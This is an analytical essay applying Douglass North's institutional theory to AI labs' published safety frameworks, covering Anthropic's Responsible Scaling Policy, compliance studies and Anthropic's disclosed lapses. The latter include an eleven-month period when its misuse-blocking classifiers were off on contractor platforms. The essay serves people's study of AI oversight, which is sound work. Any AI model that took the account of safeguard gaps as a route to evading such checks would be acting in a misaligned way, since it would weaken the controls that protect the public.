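# Safety Frameworks and Unwritten Norms in AI Labs: Douglass North's Theory Applied to Responsible Scaling Policies

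## North's theory and the labs' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will handle severe risks from its most capable models. It covers which abilities the developer would treat as dangerous, how it will test for them, what protections they require, and when it will hold a model back. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve developers had published one by December 2025. The frameworks are mostly voluntary, and developers have often followed them loosely or rewritten them.

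Douglass North (1920–2015) was an American economic historian who studied why poor countries stay poor when they could, in principle, copy the laws of rich ones. He argued that laws are only part of what governs people's conduct. People also follow unwritten expectations, and much depends on who enforces both kinds of rule. A government that rewrites its laws leaves most of these expectations and enforcement arrangements unchanged. North set out the theory in a 1990 book and condensed it in his Nobel lecture in economics in Stockholm in December 1993.

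North did not write about AI companies, and nobody seems to have published an application of his theory to their safety policies. Applying it to them is an inference, and the theory may not fit at some points. It is worth trying because the labs' record resembles those North studied, in which conduct only partly follows the written rules.

### The rules of the game

North (1994), in *Economic Performance Through Time*, the printed Nobel lecture, defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". Institutions are the rules of the game, such as the laws of football, and organisations are the players, such as Arsenal. Organisations are groups of people with a common purpose, including firms, trade unions, political parties, and the banks and universities that ordinary English calls institutions.

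The distinction between rules and players matters because the rules decide which kinds of player do well. North's example was that pirate organisations appear where the rules reward piracy, and firms appear where the rules reward production. Players in turn push to change the rules when they think they could do better under others. He thought formal rules serve whoever has the bargaining power to write them, and he did not assume that this pressure from players produces good rules.

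In North's terms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are organisations, and the laws, expectations and sanctions they work under are institutions. But a lab also has rules for its own staff, so to a researcher there it looks more like a small society than a player. A safety framework is both a promise to outsiders about what the company will do and an instruction to its own teams. North's lecture was about whole economies, so applying his theory inside one company stretches it further than applying it to the industry.

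For North, every institution consists of formal rules, informal norms and enforcement. Formal rules include laws, constitutions and property rights. Informal norms include conventions and self-imposed codes of conduct; *Institutions* (North, 1991) also lists taboos, customs and traditions. Enforcement covers who notices a breach and what they do about it. It may come from retaliation by the injured party, a person's own conscience, the disapproval of neighbours, or the state. Whether a company's published policy counts as a formal rule is open to dispute, and *What Are Institutions* (Hodgson, 2006) examines what North could have meant by "formal". "Written rule" is therefore a safer name for a rule in a document, whoever enforces it.

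Football has formal rules, unwritten norms and ways of enforcing both. A referee enforces the offside law. No law obliges a team to kick the ball out when an opponent lies injured, but players often do it, and the crowd whistles at those who don't. Two leagues with the same rulebook but different referees will play differently.

Enforcing an agreement takes money and effort, and so does finding out whether anyone has broken it. North called both of these transaction costs. A buyer can weigh grain to check the amount, but a voter who trades a vote for a politician's promise has no similar way to check what they are getting, and little reason to study the matter, since one vote hardly counts. A lab's promise to hold back a dangerous model seems more like the politician's promise, because outsiders see the announcement but few of them can measure the danger.

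In both texts, North wrote that players can sometimes keep bargains without an outside enforcer if they deal with each other repeatedly, know how the others behaved before, and are few in number. Cooperation gets hard when those conditions fail or when the players expect a final round. The leading AI developers are few and deal with each other often, but they know rather little about each other's internal conduct.

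### Why norms change more slowly than rules

According to North, norms "usually change only gradually", and nobody can repeal one in an afternoon as a legislature can repeal a statute. He explains this by how people learn. People interpret the world with mental models, which they build from their own experience and from what those around them teach them. People who share a culture have roughly similar models and pass them down, along with their norms. Nobody enacted these norms, and each person keeps following them partly because they expect everyone else to.

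The same formal rules therefore give different results in different places. Suppose a country adopts, word for word, the contract law of a richer one. The law works in the richer country because judges mostly refuse bribes, debtors feel some shame at default, and lenders count on both. Copying the law does not bring these norms with it. If lenders expect judges to take bribes, they will keep lending to relatives and the law will go unused. North applied this point to the Eastern Europe of his day, arguing that importing Western rules was not enough for good economic performance and that privatisation was no panacea. He added that norms give a set of rules its legitimacy, so even revolutions change less than revolutionaries hope. One of his cases was Japan, whose culture survived the American occupation after 1945. He also allowed that good norms can sustain an economy under bad rules, depending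 on how strictly those rules are enforced.

North did not say how fast norms change or how to measure the rate, and he conceded that the importance of informal constraints is very hard to test. An observer also risks arguing in a circle by inferring a norm from how people behave and then using the norm to explain that behaviour. Wallis (2019), an economist who had earlier written with North, made a related complaint that a norm people do not follow is not a norm, while people break rules all the time, so the two differ in kind and sorting them into formal and informal causes confusion. If Wallis is right, the claim that people follow norms more reliably than rules is true by definition and explains nothing. North's theory yields a real prediction only if the observer identifies the norm beforehand, using evidence other than the behaviour to be explained, such as what colleagues criticise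 each other for.

Another concern is how new the labs' norms are. The norms North described had lasted for generations, sometimes centuries, while Anthropic was founded in 2021. An expectation that a few hundred people have shared for a few years may not last as long, particularly at a company that keeps hiring.

### One model's path through a framework

The steps of a framework are easiest to see in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced. In a hypothetical case, Anthropic is training a new model under that version and is worried about weapons.

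Anthropic's safety framework starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which existing protections no longer suffice. The weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tied this threshold to a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one step above ASL-2, its baseline at the time.

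Anthropic would first check whether the new model differed enough from the last fully tested one to need a comprehensive assessment. The trigger was either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated refinements. A model with six times the effective compute would therefore need an assessment, ideally within about a month. Staff would map the ways someone could use the model to do catastrophic harm and design tests for the skills required. They would run the tests on a version without the usual safety training, because a thief or a clever user might get round that training, and would allow for the tools a realistic attacker would have. They would also informally forecast how much better the model might do by the next round of testing.

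Suppose the results show plainly that the model helps a biology student, but nobody can tell whether the help is "significant". Anthropic had committed to treating a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was well below. Staff put their evidence in a Capability Report, and the decision is then made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. In this case Anthropic cannot show that the model is well below the threshold, so ASL-3 applies.

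ASL-3 sets requirements for deployment and security. For deployment, Anthropic needs several layers of defence against misuse, and testers acting as attackers must find it very hard to get seriously dangerous help consistently. For security, it must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from criminal gangs, corporate spies and most other thieves, though not from a state that specifically targets the company. Anthropic expected this security work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. A Safeguards Report goes to the same two people. If it satisfies them and a follow-up assessment shows that the model does not need the next level, they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, and the release can go ahead.

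If the safeguards are not ready, the two may approve a quicker or simpler substitute that gives the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. Without such a substitute, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the gap was in security, delete the weights. It would also stop training any model of comparable or greater capability until it had met the security standard. A commitment to stop training or release until the safeguards exist is called a pause clause. Anthropic thought the harsher steps would rarely be necessary.

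Much of this procedure depends on words such as "sufficiently", "compelling" and "highly unlikely". No document can settle how they apply to a particular set of test results, so the people making the decision must judge, presumably guided by what their colleagues would respect. Two labs could therefore adopt identical text and still reach different decisions about the same model. North makes the same point, on a much larger scale, about borrowed laws.

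The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July; Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on December 2. It keeps the basic structure of earlier versions but is looser. Anthropic kept the thresholds but replaced fixed lists of future controls with arguments that the risk is under control. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The February 2026 rewrite that introduced this arrangement also removed the unconditional pause clause.

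Judgement matters at least as much now. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic can count it as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. On November 10, 2026, the company reported in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that this determination rested on what Anthropic expected from future models, and that a company document from the day before had placed its newest released model below the threshold while calling that assessment uncertain. Zinner also noted that both can be true. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold leads to more security work, closer monitoring and outside review of the Risk Reports, but it requires Anthropic to delay only if certain conditions about its competitors are met. Twenty days after the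 filing, Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### From one policy to twelve

METR proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to adopt one, that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more signed up later. By the end of 2025, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia had also published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had not, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the second *International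 AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

The twelve written frameworks are partly similar. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve have a provision for changing the policy. The format began at one AI lab and has spread to a chip maker, a social media company and a Korean search company. Under North's theory, it should work differently in each because their histories and habits differ.

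*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the same number of developers, found the commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept them. A developer that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median score.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) wrote that keeping control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Whether they are willing depends largely on norms, while requiring them to do so takes rules and someone to enforce them. A gap between the written rules and the norms might explain why developers have complied weakly. A simpler explanation, which doesn't need North's theory, is that the promises are vague and expensive, and companies skimp on such promises whatever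 their staff believe.

North's theory also bears on which safety practices will outlast the people who introduced them and withstand pressure from competitors who do without them. North held that political institutions are stable only when organisations with a stake in them support them. If the same is true of safety practices, one that everybody at a lab believes in could still disappear because no organisation gains by keeping it. Unwritten norms may therefore not outlast written clauses, although a quick reading of North suggests they will.

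## Whether a published safety framework is a formal rule

A voluntary safety framework fails the test for formal rules that North gave in 2002, in letters to the British economist Geoffrey Hodgson, although its version numbers, thresholds and officer in charge make it look like a formal rule. The letters also discussed a separate question, whether a firm is an institution or an organisation. Knowing that a lab is an organisation does not tell anyone whether a court would enforce its policies, but readers of North often confuse the two questions, treating organisations as formal and everything outside them as informal.

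### The lab as a player and as a set of rules

Hodgson pointed out in 2006 that when North called organisations players, he may have been either defining them as single actors or simplifying, as mathematicians do when they ignore a satellite's shape and spin and treat it as a particle to calculate its path. Hodgson thought only the simplification was defensible. A firm consists of people who often want different things, and it cannot work without rules about who belongs, who is in charge and who answers to whom. Since North defined institutions as rules, Hodgson concluded that a firm must be a special kind of institution.

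North half conceded this in his first letter, of September 10, 2002. He wrote that organisations could count as institutions for certain purposes, but that his own subject was change in whole economies, where he could ignore how a firm reached its decisions. Hodgson wrote back to ask whether North treated organisations as players only when studying the whole system, and whether he would accept that they had players and rules of their own inside them, which made them a type of institution. On October 7 North replied that he agreed completely on both points.

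North did not stick to this wording. Hodgson (2016), in *Introduction to the Douglass C. North Memorial Issue*, noted that North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast again contrasted organisations with institutions in their 2009 book, and then said that most organisations have an institutional structure inside them. Still, North's account of whole economies does not seem to depend on denying what he granted in the letters. Someone studying a lab can therefore choose the level that suits the question, if they say which one they are using.

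Within the industry, Anthropic is a player, and its framework is both a promise to outsiders and an attempt to change the rules, as North expected of players. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic made recommendations for every developer but said it could not commit to following them alone. It also endorsed SB 53, a California AI safety law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the labs' frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's framework is not itself an industry rule, though, because Anthropic has no authority over competitors such as OpenAI. The expectation that a serious developer will publish a framework might be one. Twelve developers had done so by the end of 2025, which is some evidence of such an expectation, but they could also have been copying each other for good publicity.

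Inside the company, the same document is a set of rules and the players are employees. Under the current version, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts, and interprets the policy. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and can report it to someone other than the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, to correct any breach it finds, and to protect whoever reported it. The board hears about these reports every quarter. Only the board can approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

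North defined an organisation as people with a common purpose, which largely overlooks disagreement among them. Anthropic does not assume that its staff all want the same thing. Its policy requires a public list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company warns that work on these goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and may require sacrifices from some teams.

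Suppose a lab releases a model before its testers have finished their report. If we treat the lab as a player, the explanation might be that the company thought a month's lead over its rivals was worth some embarrassment. If we treat it as a set of rules, the explanation might be that the head of product overruled the testers, the officer let it go, and nobody's career suffered. Both can be true of the same release, but the remedy for the first is to penalize the company more for breaking promises, while the remedy for the second is to give the testers more power. An observer who confuses the two levels can easily mistake an internal dispute for company strategy.

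### Three meanings of "formal"

Hodgson found three different distinctions behind the words "formal" and "informal", and complained that North had not said which he meant:

- **Legal or nonlegal.** A tax code is formal. A club's dress code is informal, even if the club prints it.
- **Explicit or tacit.** The printed dress code is now formal, along with anything else that people have put into words. Informal rules are those that people follow without stating them.
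- **Designed or spontaneous.** Somebody planned the formal rules, while the informal ones grew up without a plan. The Austrian economist Carl Menger drew this distinction in the nineteenth century.

North replied in October 2002 that "Formal rules are enforced by courts and things like that." Informal norms, he said, are usually enforced by a person's peers, who penalize anyone who does not live up to them. His test is therefore who enforces a rule, and writing a norm down does not make it formal. His Nobel lecture is consistent with this test, since it lists "self-imposed codes of conduct" among the informal constraints. A voluntary safety framework is a clear example of such a code, and Anthropic was still calling its own policy voluntary in December 2026. By North's test, such a framework is a written informal norm.

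North also told Hodgson that he did not regard informal norms as rules in the same sense as formal ones. Hodgson took this to mean that North had confined institutions to law. That reading goes too far, because North counted informal norms as part of every institution. A framework can therefore be part of the AI industry's institutions without being a formal rule.

However, North mostly used "self-imposed" for individuals, such as a legislator who votes on principle and suffers for it. A safety framework is self-imposed only when the company is treated as the player. Management imposes it on the company's engineers. If an engineer's contract requires them to follow company policy, the lab can discipline them for a breach, and a court may well back the lab. The engineer probably has no matching claim if the lab departs from its own framework. So the same clause could be a formal rule for the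 staff and an informal norm for the company.

This is consistent with Hodgson's later view, in *Formal and informal institutions* (2025), that a rule is formal if the state could enforce it as a last resort, even if it never has to. The rule that drivers keep to one side of the road is formal because it is law, although most drivers follow it for their own safety. The terms of a private contract are also formal, because a court can enforce them, and so are some rules particular to one corporation. Written rules without legal backing, such as those in a book on table manners, are informal. Hodgson considered requiring formal rules to be written as well as legal, but decided that this would add nothing because the legal requirement already separated formal rules from informal ones.

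One of Anthropic's promises is an informal norm that limits which formal rules the company will make. Anthropic says it will not impose contract terms that would stop employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Such terms might be enforceable in court, but the promise to leave them out is part of a voluntary policy.

The loosest part of North's test is the phrase "and things like that". As Hodgson noted, North in 2005 called the rules of football formal, although referees and leagues enforce them and courts hardly ever do. If a league's disciplinary panel is enough like a court, a lab's board or its Responsible Scaling Officer might be too. In a 2004 article, the political scientists Gretchen Helmke and Steven Levitsky gave a broader definition, which makes every published safety framework formal. They called a rule formal if people create, communicate and enforce it through channels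 widely accepted as official, and they expressly included the official rules of corporations.

Hodgson objects that "official" is too vague. Governments promote some languages and try to regulate spelling, and he doubts that this turns a language into a formal institution. His objection works less well for a company policy, where everyone can see which channel is official. A stronger reason not to count the lab's officer as a court is that the officer works for the company whose conduct is in question and shares the final decision with its chief executive, whereas a football league's panel does not play in the matches it judges. The comparison with football is closer within the lab, because the officer may be much like a league panel to a junior researcher. It fails when applied to the company's promises to the outside world.

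### Four cases

A criminal statute is formal under all three meanings, and a half-conscious habit of politeness is informal under all three. But much of what governs safety in a lab is formal under some meanings and informal under others, as four cases show.

| Case | Legal or nonlegal | Explicit or tacit | Designed or spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Informal | Formal | Formal |
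| The same text, once a statute penalises departures from it | Formal | Formal | Formal |
| An unwritten custom of delaying a launch when testers object | Informal | Depends on whether staff ever state it | Depends on how it began |
| A written company rule that everyone ignores | Not formal, and perhaps not a norm either | Formal | Formal |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI recounts that Anthropic also undertook to appoint the officer and to keep the policy up to date. These commitments were clearly deliberate and explicit. But the United States had no law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so outsiders could do little to enforce them except threaten Anthropic's reputation. The 2023 policy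 was therefore informal, unless a general law against misleading the public applied to it. Hodgson's word "could" leaves room for that exception, because such a law might cover some published promises.

Suppose a legislature starts fining developers that depart from their published frameworks. A framework's text stays the same, and its status changes only under the legal meaning of "formal", but the effects may be considerable. The company now has to consider fines. Hodgson argues that people obey laws partly because they accept the authority behind them, so employees may also see the clauses differently. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 for a similar reason, saying that with a law in place, developers could not quietly abandon their commitments when competition intensified. North described a comparable change among medieval merchants, who at first enforced their published codes of conduct by shunning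 cheats, before some of those practices became law.

California's SB 53 requires developers, under penalty of fines, to publish a safety framework and keep the commitments in it. Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet this requirement and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Both cover biological weapons and the sabotage of human plans by AI systems. Because the statute backs only the Frontier Compliance Framework, whether "Anthropic's safety framework" is a formal rule depends on which document is meant.

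The unwritten custom of delaying a release when testers object is informal by the legal test, but it need not be tacit or spontaneous, two terms people use loosely. Staff may say at every launch meeting that they do not release a model over the testers' objections, and a founder may have started the custom deliberately. It is a norm in North's sense because colleagues expect the delay and would make life unpleasant for a manager who went ahead anyway.

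Delays alone are not enough to show that such a custom exists. Anthropic's pause in November 2026, which Eadicicco reported, showed that the company was willing to hold models back on that occasion, but not that staff expect a pause whenever testers object or that anyone would suffer for refusing one. The current policy also leaves room for delays that no clause requires, since Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases beyond those it lists. Outsiders cannot tell from a delay alone whether it came from a written clause, an unwritten custom or one executive's decision.

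The ignored company rule is the hardest of the four to classify. It is formal if "formal" means explicit or designed, but those definitions put a rule nobody follows in the same category as a working constitution, which is a good reason not to rely on either. Under North's test it is not formal, because no court enforces it. It is hardly an informal norm either, because no colleague minds when someone breaks it. Unlike a law, which stays formal through years of being ignored as long as the state could enforce it, a voluntary clause has nothing to enforce it once people stop caring.

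Whether a framework is "an informal norm in writing" therefore has to be judged clause by clause. Employees might be appalled if someone skipped the tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, but not notice if a report came out three weeks late. The drafters don't treat every clause alike either. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

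### Where the legal test strains North's theory

The legal test sorts these cases best, but it fits poorly with another part of North's theory. If a framework is an informal norm, North's theory implies it should change slowly, yet Anthropic went through five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

Hodgson questions how slowly norms change and collected cases of fast change. Foot-binding in China lasted a thousand years, then disappeared within a generation. In Britain, the share of adults who thought homosexual acts always or mostly wrong fell from 69% in 1990 to 30% in 2010, which he attributes partly to new laws. Even these changes took decades, whereas a board can amend a company policy in a meeting.

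A voluntary framework depends on the kind of enforcement North associated with norms, but the company can change it at least as quickly as a legislature changes a statute. North's two categories combine who enforces a constraint with how fast it can change. These probably did go together most of the time in the societies he studied, but they don't for company policies. The durability of informal norms is therefore no reason to expect frameworks to last. If anything here changes slowly, it is more likely to be what employees expect of each other, because the board cannot amend those expectations.

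Another objection is that the legal test puts a board-approved policy with a complaints procedure in the same class as table manners. Hodgson answers that informal rules can be subdivided by how strict they are, whether anyone has written them down, or how people enforce them, depending on which difference matters to the researcher. In 2006 he also doubted that legal penalties and social disapproval were so different, since both are unpleasant and people often obey the law out of conviction. This is plausible for a lab, since an employee who loses the respect of every colleague may be worse off than a company that pays a modest fine.

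### Whether an ignored rule is still a rule

Hodgson wrote in 2006 that "Ignored laws are not rules." He defined rules as customary, so he thought a new law was merely a declaration until people had got used to obeying it and had come to feel that they should. His examples of ignored laws were speed limits that drivers break and restaurant smoking bans that diners in continental Europe disregarded.

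A rule can go unused without being ignored. Hodgson remarked that the British monarchy does not cease to exist when the whole royal family is asleep. Its powers remain when nobody is exercising them. Similarly, a pause clause may go unused for years because no model has met its conditions. To show that a lab ignored the clause, a critic needs a case in which the conditions were met and the lab carried on. But Hodgson added that powers can lapse if people exercise them too seldom. A clause that nobody has had to apply is at some risk of this, since no one at the lab has practice in stopping.

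Hodgson seems to have softened his position by 2025. In *Formal and informal institutions*, he wrote that people often ignore some formal rules, and gave the example of caste discrimination in India, which persists although it is illegal. He also dropped "customary" from his definition of a rule, which became an injunction or disposition to do something in certain circumstances. Under this definition, an ignored law is still a rule, though an ineffective one.

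North's theory could accommodate much of the stricter view. His argument about borrowed laws would still hold, but he would have to reword it to say that two countries with the same contract law and different habits have the same legal text but different formal rules.

If an ignored rule is not a rule, as the harder view holds, North would lose the separation between a rule and its enforcement, which he treated as different parts of an institution. That separation matters for safety frameworks because anyone judging compliance has to be able to say that a lab broke its word. Suppose one lab sometimes breaks its testing clause and another has never followed its own. On the harder view, the first lab has broken a rule but the second had no rule to break, so the lab that complied less would have the better record. The harder view would also extend the problem that Wallis raised about norms to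 formal rules. If rules and norms both stop existing when they are ignored, both match conduct by definition, and a gap between rules and norms cannot explain why labs comply weakly.

It is better to separate what a document requires from who would object if the lab did something else. Classifying a framework as a written rule establishes only what it requires, and finding out who would object takes evidence about people. Ignored text is still worth recording because it can come back into force. Hodgson himself acknowledged that a mere proclamation may later become an effective rule through persuasion or enforcement. For example, a new safety officer could start applying a forgotten clause, which would be easier than writing a new one.

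## How far labs have kept to their published commitments

The best-supported criticism of how labs follow their safety frameworks is that they make promises outsiders can't check. There are also some documented cases of late or incomplete work, mostly from Anthropic's own disclosures. There is little public evidence that a lab knowingly broke a clear commitment still in force, partly because outsiders would have trouble finding it.

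Suppose a lab promises to publish its safety test results within 30 days of releasing a model. If it never publishes them, that is an open breach. If it publishes them on day 45, it has kept the promise late. If it gives the model to fifty business customers and argues that this was a preview and so not a "release", it is reading a vague term leniently. And if it had promised only to run the tests, outsiders could not tell whether it had done so. (Changing 30 days to 90 in advance would be an amendment, which breaks nothing.)

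Of these, only an open breach shows fairly plainly that the lab put something else ahead of its promise. Lateness may come from bad planning, and people can honestly disagree about what a vague term means. A lab may also have fully kept a promise that nobody can verify.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, shortly before the first safety framework appeared, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the first comprehensive study of whether AI companies keep their promises to governments.

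The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the commitments. For each company and indicator, they searched for documents the company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 if they did not or if the search found nothing. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

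The sixteen companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The other ten averaged 41%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

Scores differed even more between commitments than between most companies:

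| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing safety information | 53% | 0 |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
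| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The score for marking AI-made content is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. The paper gives two figures for protecting model weights, which differ only because its text lists the software company Palantir among those scoring zero, while its results table gives Palantir full marks. Protecting weights ranks last among the commitments with either figure.

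A zero in this study means that a company had not published adequate proof that it had kept a commitment. The companies had never promised to publish such proof, except on public reporting. Secrecy also makes sense for some commitments, since describing in detail how a company guards its model weights would help people steal them. But secrecy is a poor explanation for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because people have to know about a reward to respond to it.

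The scoring was lenient in other respects. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a constructive step even when its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them.

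The 53% average is therefore the share of indicators for which companies had published enough evidence to satisfy the researchers, and the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower. The study better supports the conclusion that the leading labs could show evidence of compliance on more indicators than the other signatories, though even that difference may partly reflect how much they publish.

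### Why scores for the frameworks do not measure conduct

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by six researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, compared the twelve published frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider".

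Anthropic's framework scored 34% and OpenAI's 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped write, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the score does not cover the 2026 rewrite.

These figures measure what companies wrote, not whether they complied. The researchers took each document at face value and did not look at other company documents or at internal practice. A lab could therefore score well without doing anything it promised, or score badly because it wrote little about the careful testing it does. The researchers also checked only whether a process appeared in the text, and could not tell whether it was any good. A company could earn points for defining a capability threshold even if it had set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in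 time.

Vague commitments are hard to break, so the wording still matters when judging whether a lab has kept them. xAI, which makes the Grok models, wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but did not describe them, and almost any security arrangement would fit that statement. Most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. They were clearer about procedure. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but a lab can follow a clear procedure and still reach whatever decision it likes.

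Outside checks could make up for some of this vagueness, but few exist. Bengio and colleagues found that outsiders had done little to assess whether developers comply with their frameworks, because most frameworks were recent, little information was public, and no standardised external audits existed. They also identified a gap in the evidence on how far companies meet their voluntary commitments. None of the twelve frameworks contained a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

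Basic safety information is often missing for finished products too. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no third-party test data for 23. The survey is evidence of how little outsiders can see, but it doesn't show that any developer broke a promise, since many may never have promised to publish such results.

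In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Like earlier grades, these don't show how many of its own rules each company kept, because the institute's index covers many aspects of safety besides frameworks. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments, but that finding concerns amendments rather than compliance.

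In North's terms, measuring compliance has high transaction costs, and nobody outside the labs has both the access and the duty to do it. Most of what outsiders know about particular lapses comes from the labs themselves.

### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of the policy:

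- It had promised to test its models every three months, and finished its most recent round three days late. The company replied that the extra time had made the tests better.
- It had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing how well a model works on its own, without updating the policy. Anthropic said the text was ambiguous about whether it had to, and that the new tests were stronger.
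- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, and began to track such gaps.
- In one area it had not designed the tests to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned, which concerned a sixfold increase in scale. The company said that its methods could not give confident predictions of this kind, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

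The first lapse was a trivial delay. Whether the second counts as a lapse depends on how one reads the policy. The other two are more serious, because testing is meant to find a dangerous ability before someone else does, and a test that doesn't bring out a model's best performance may miss it. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It may be right, but it was judging its own conduct, and no outsider confirmed that the list was complete.

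In three of the four cases, Anthropic also changed the policy's wording. For example, it extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That is reasonable if the old rule was badly designed, but it also means the same conduct would no longer count as a lapse.

A much larger failure became public in August 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic had begun releasing models with its ASL-3 protections. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers as they occur. For the next eleven months, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's second Risk Report. A setting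 meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning.

Anthropic had said it would let some users work without the classifiers, and in its non-binding 2024 plans it said it would check that such users were trustworthy. This exemption hardly covers the contractors, because outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

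After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search every message people had sent through the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public. It also said the discovery made it more likely that other, unknown failures of the same kind existed, and it raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

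On a plain reading, Anthropic fell short of its own safety standard for almost a year, apparently without anyone deciding to. A company can sincerely believe it is complying and be wrong, and a strong norm among its staff doesn't help if none of them knows that a safeguard is off. The case is therefore weak evidence that labs break their rules because their staff don't believe in them, and stronger evidence that Anthropic did not check its safeguards thoroughly. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms at all in its first Risk Report, which it published while the gap was still open.

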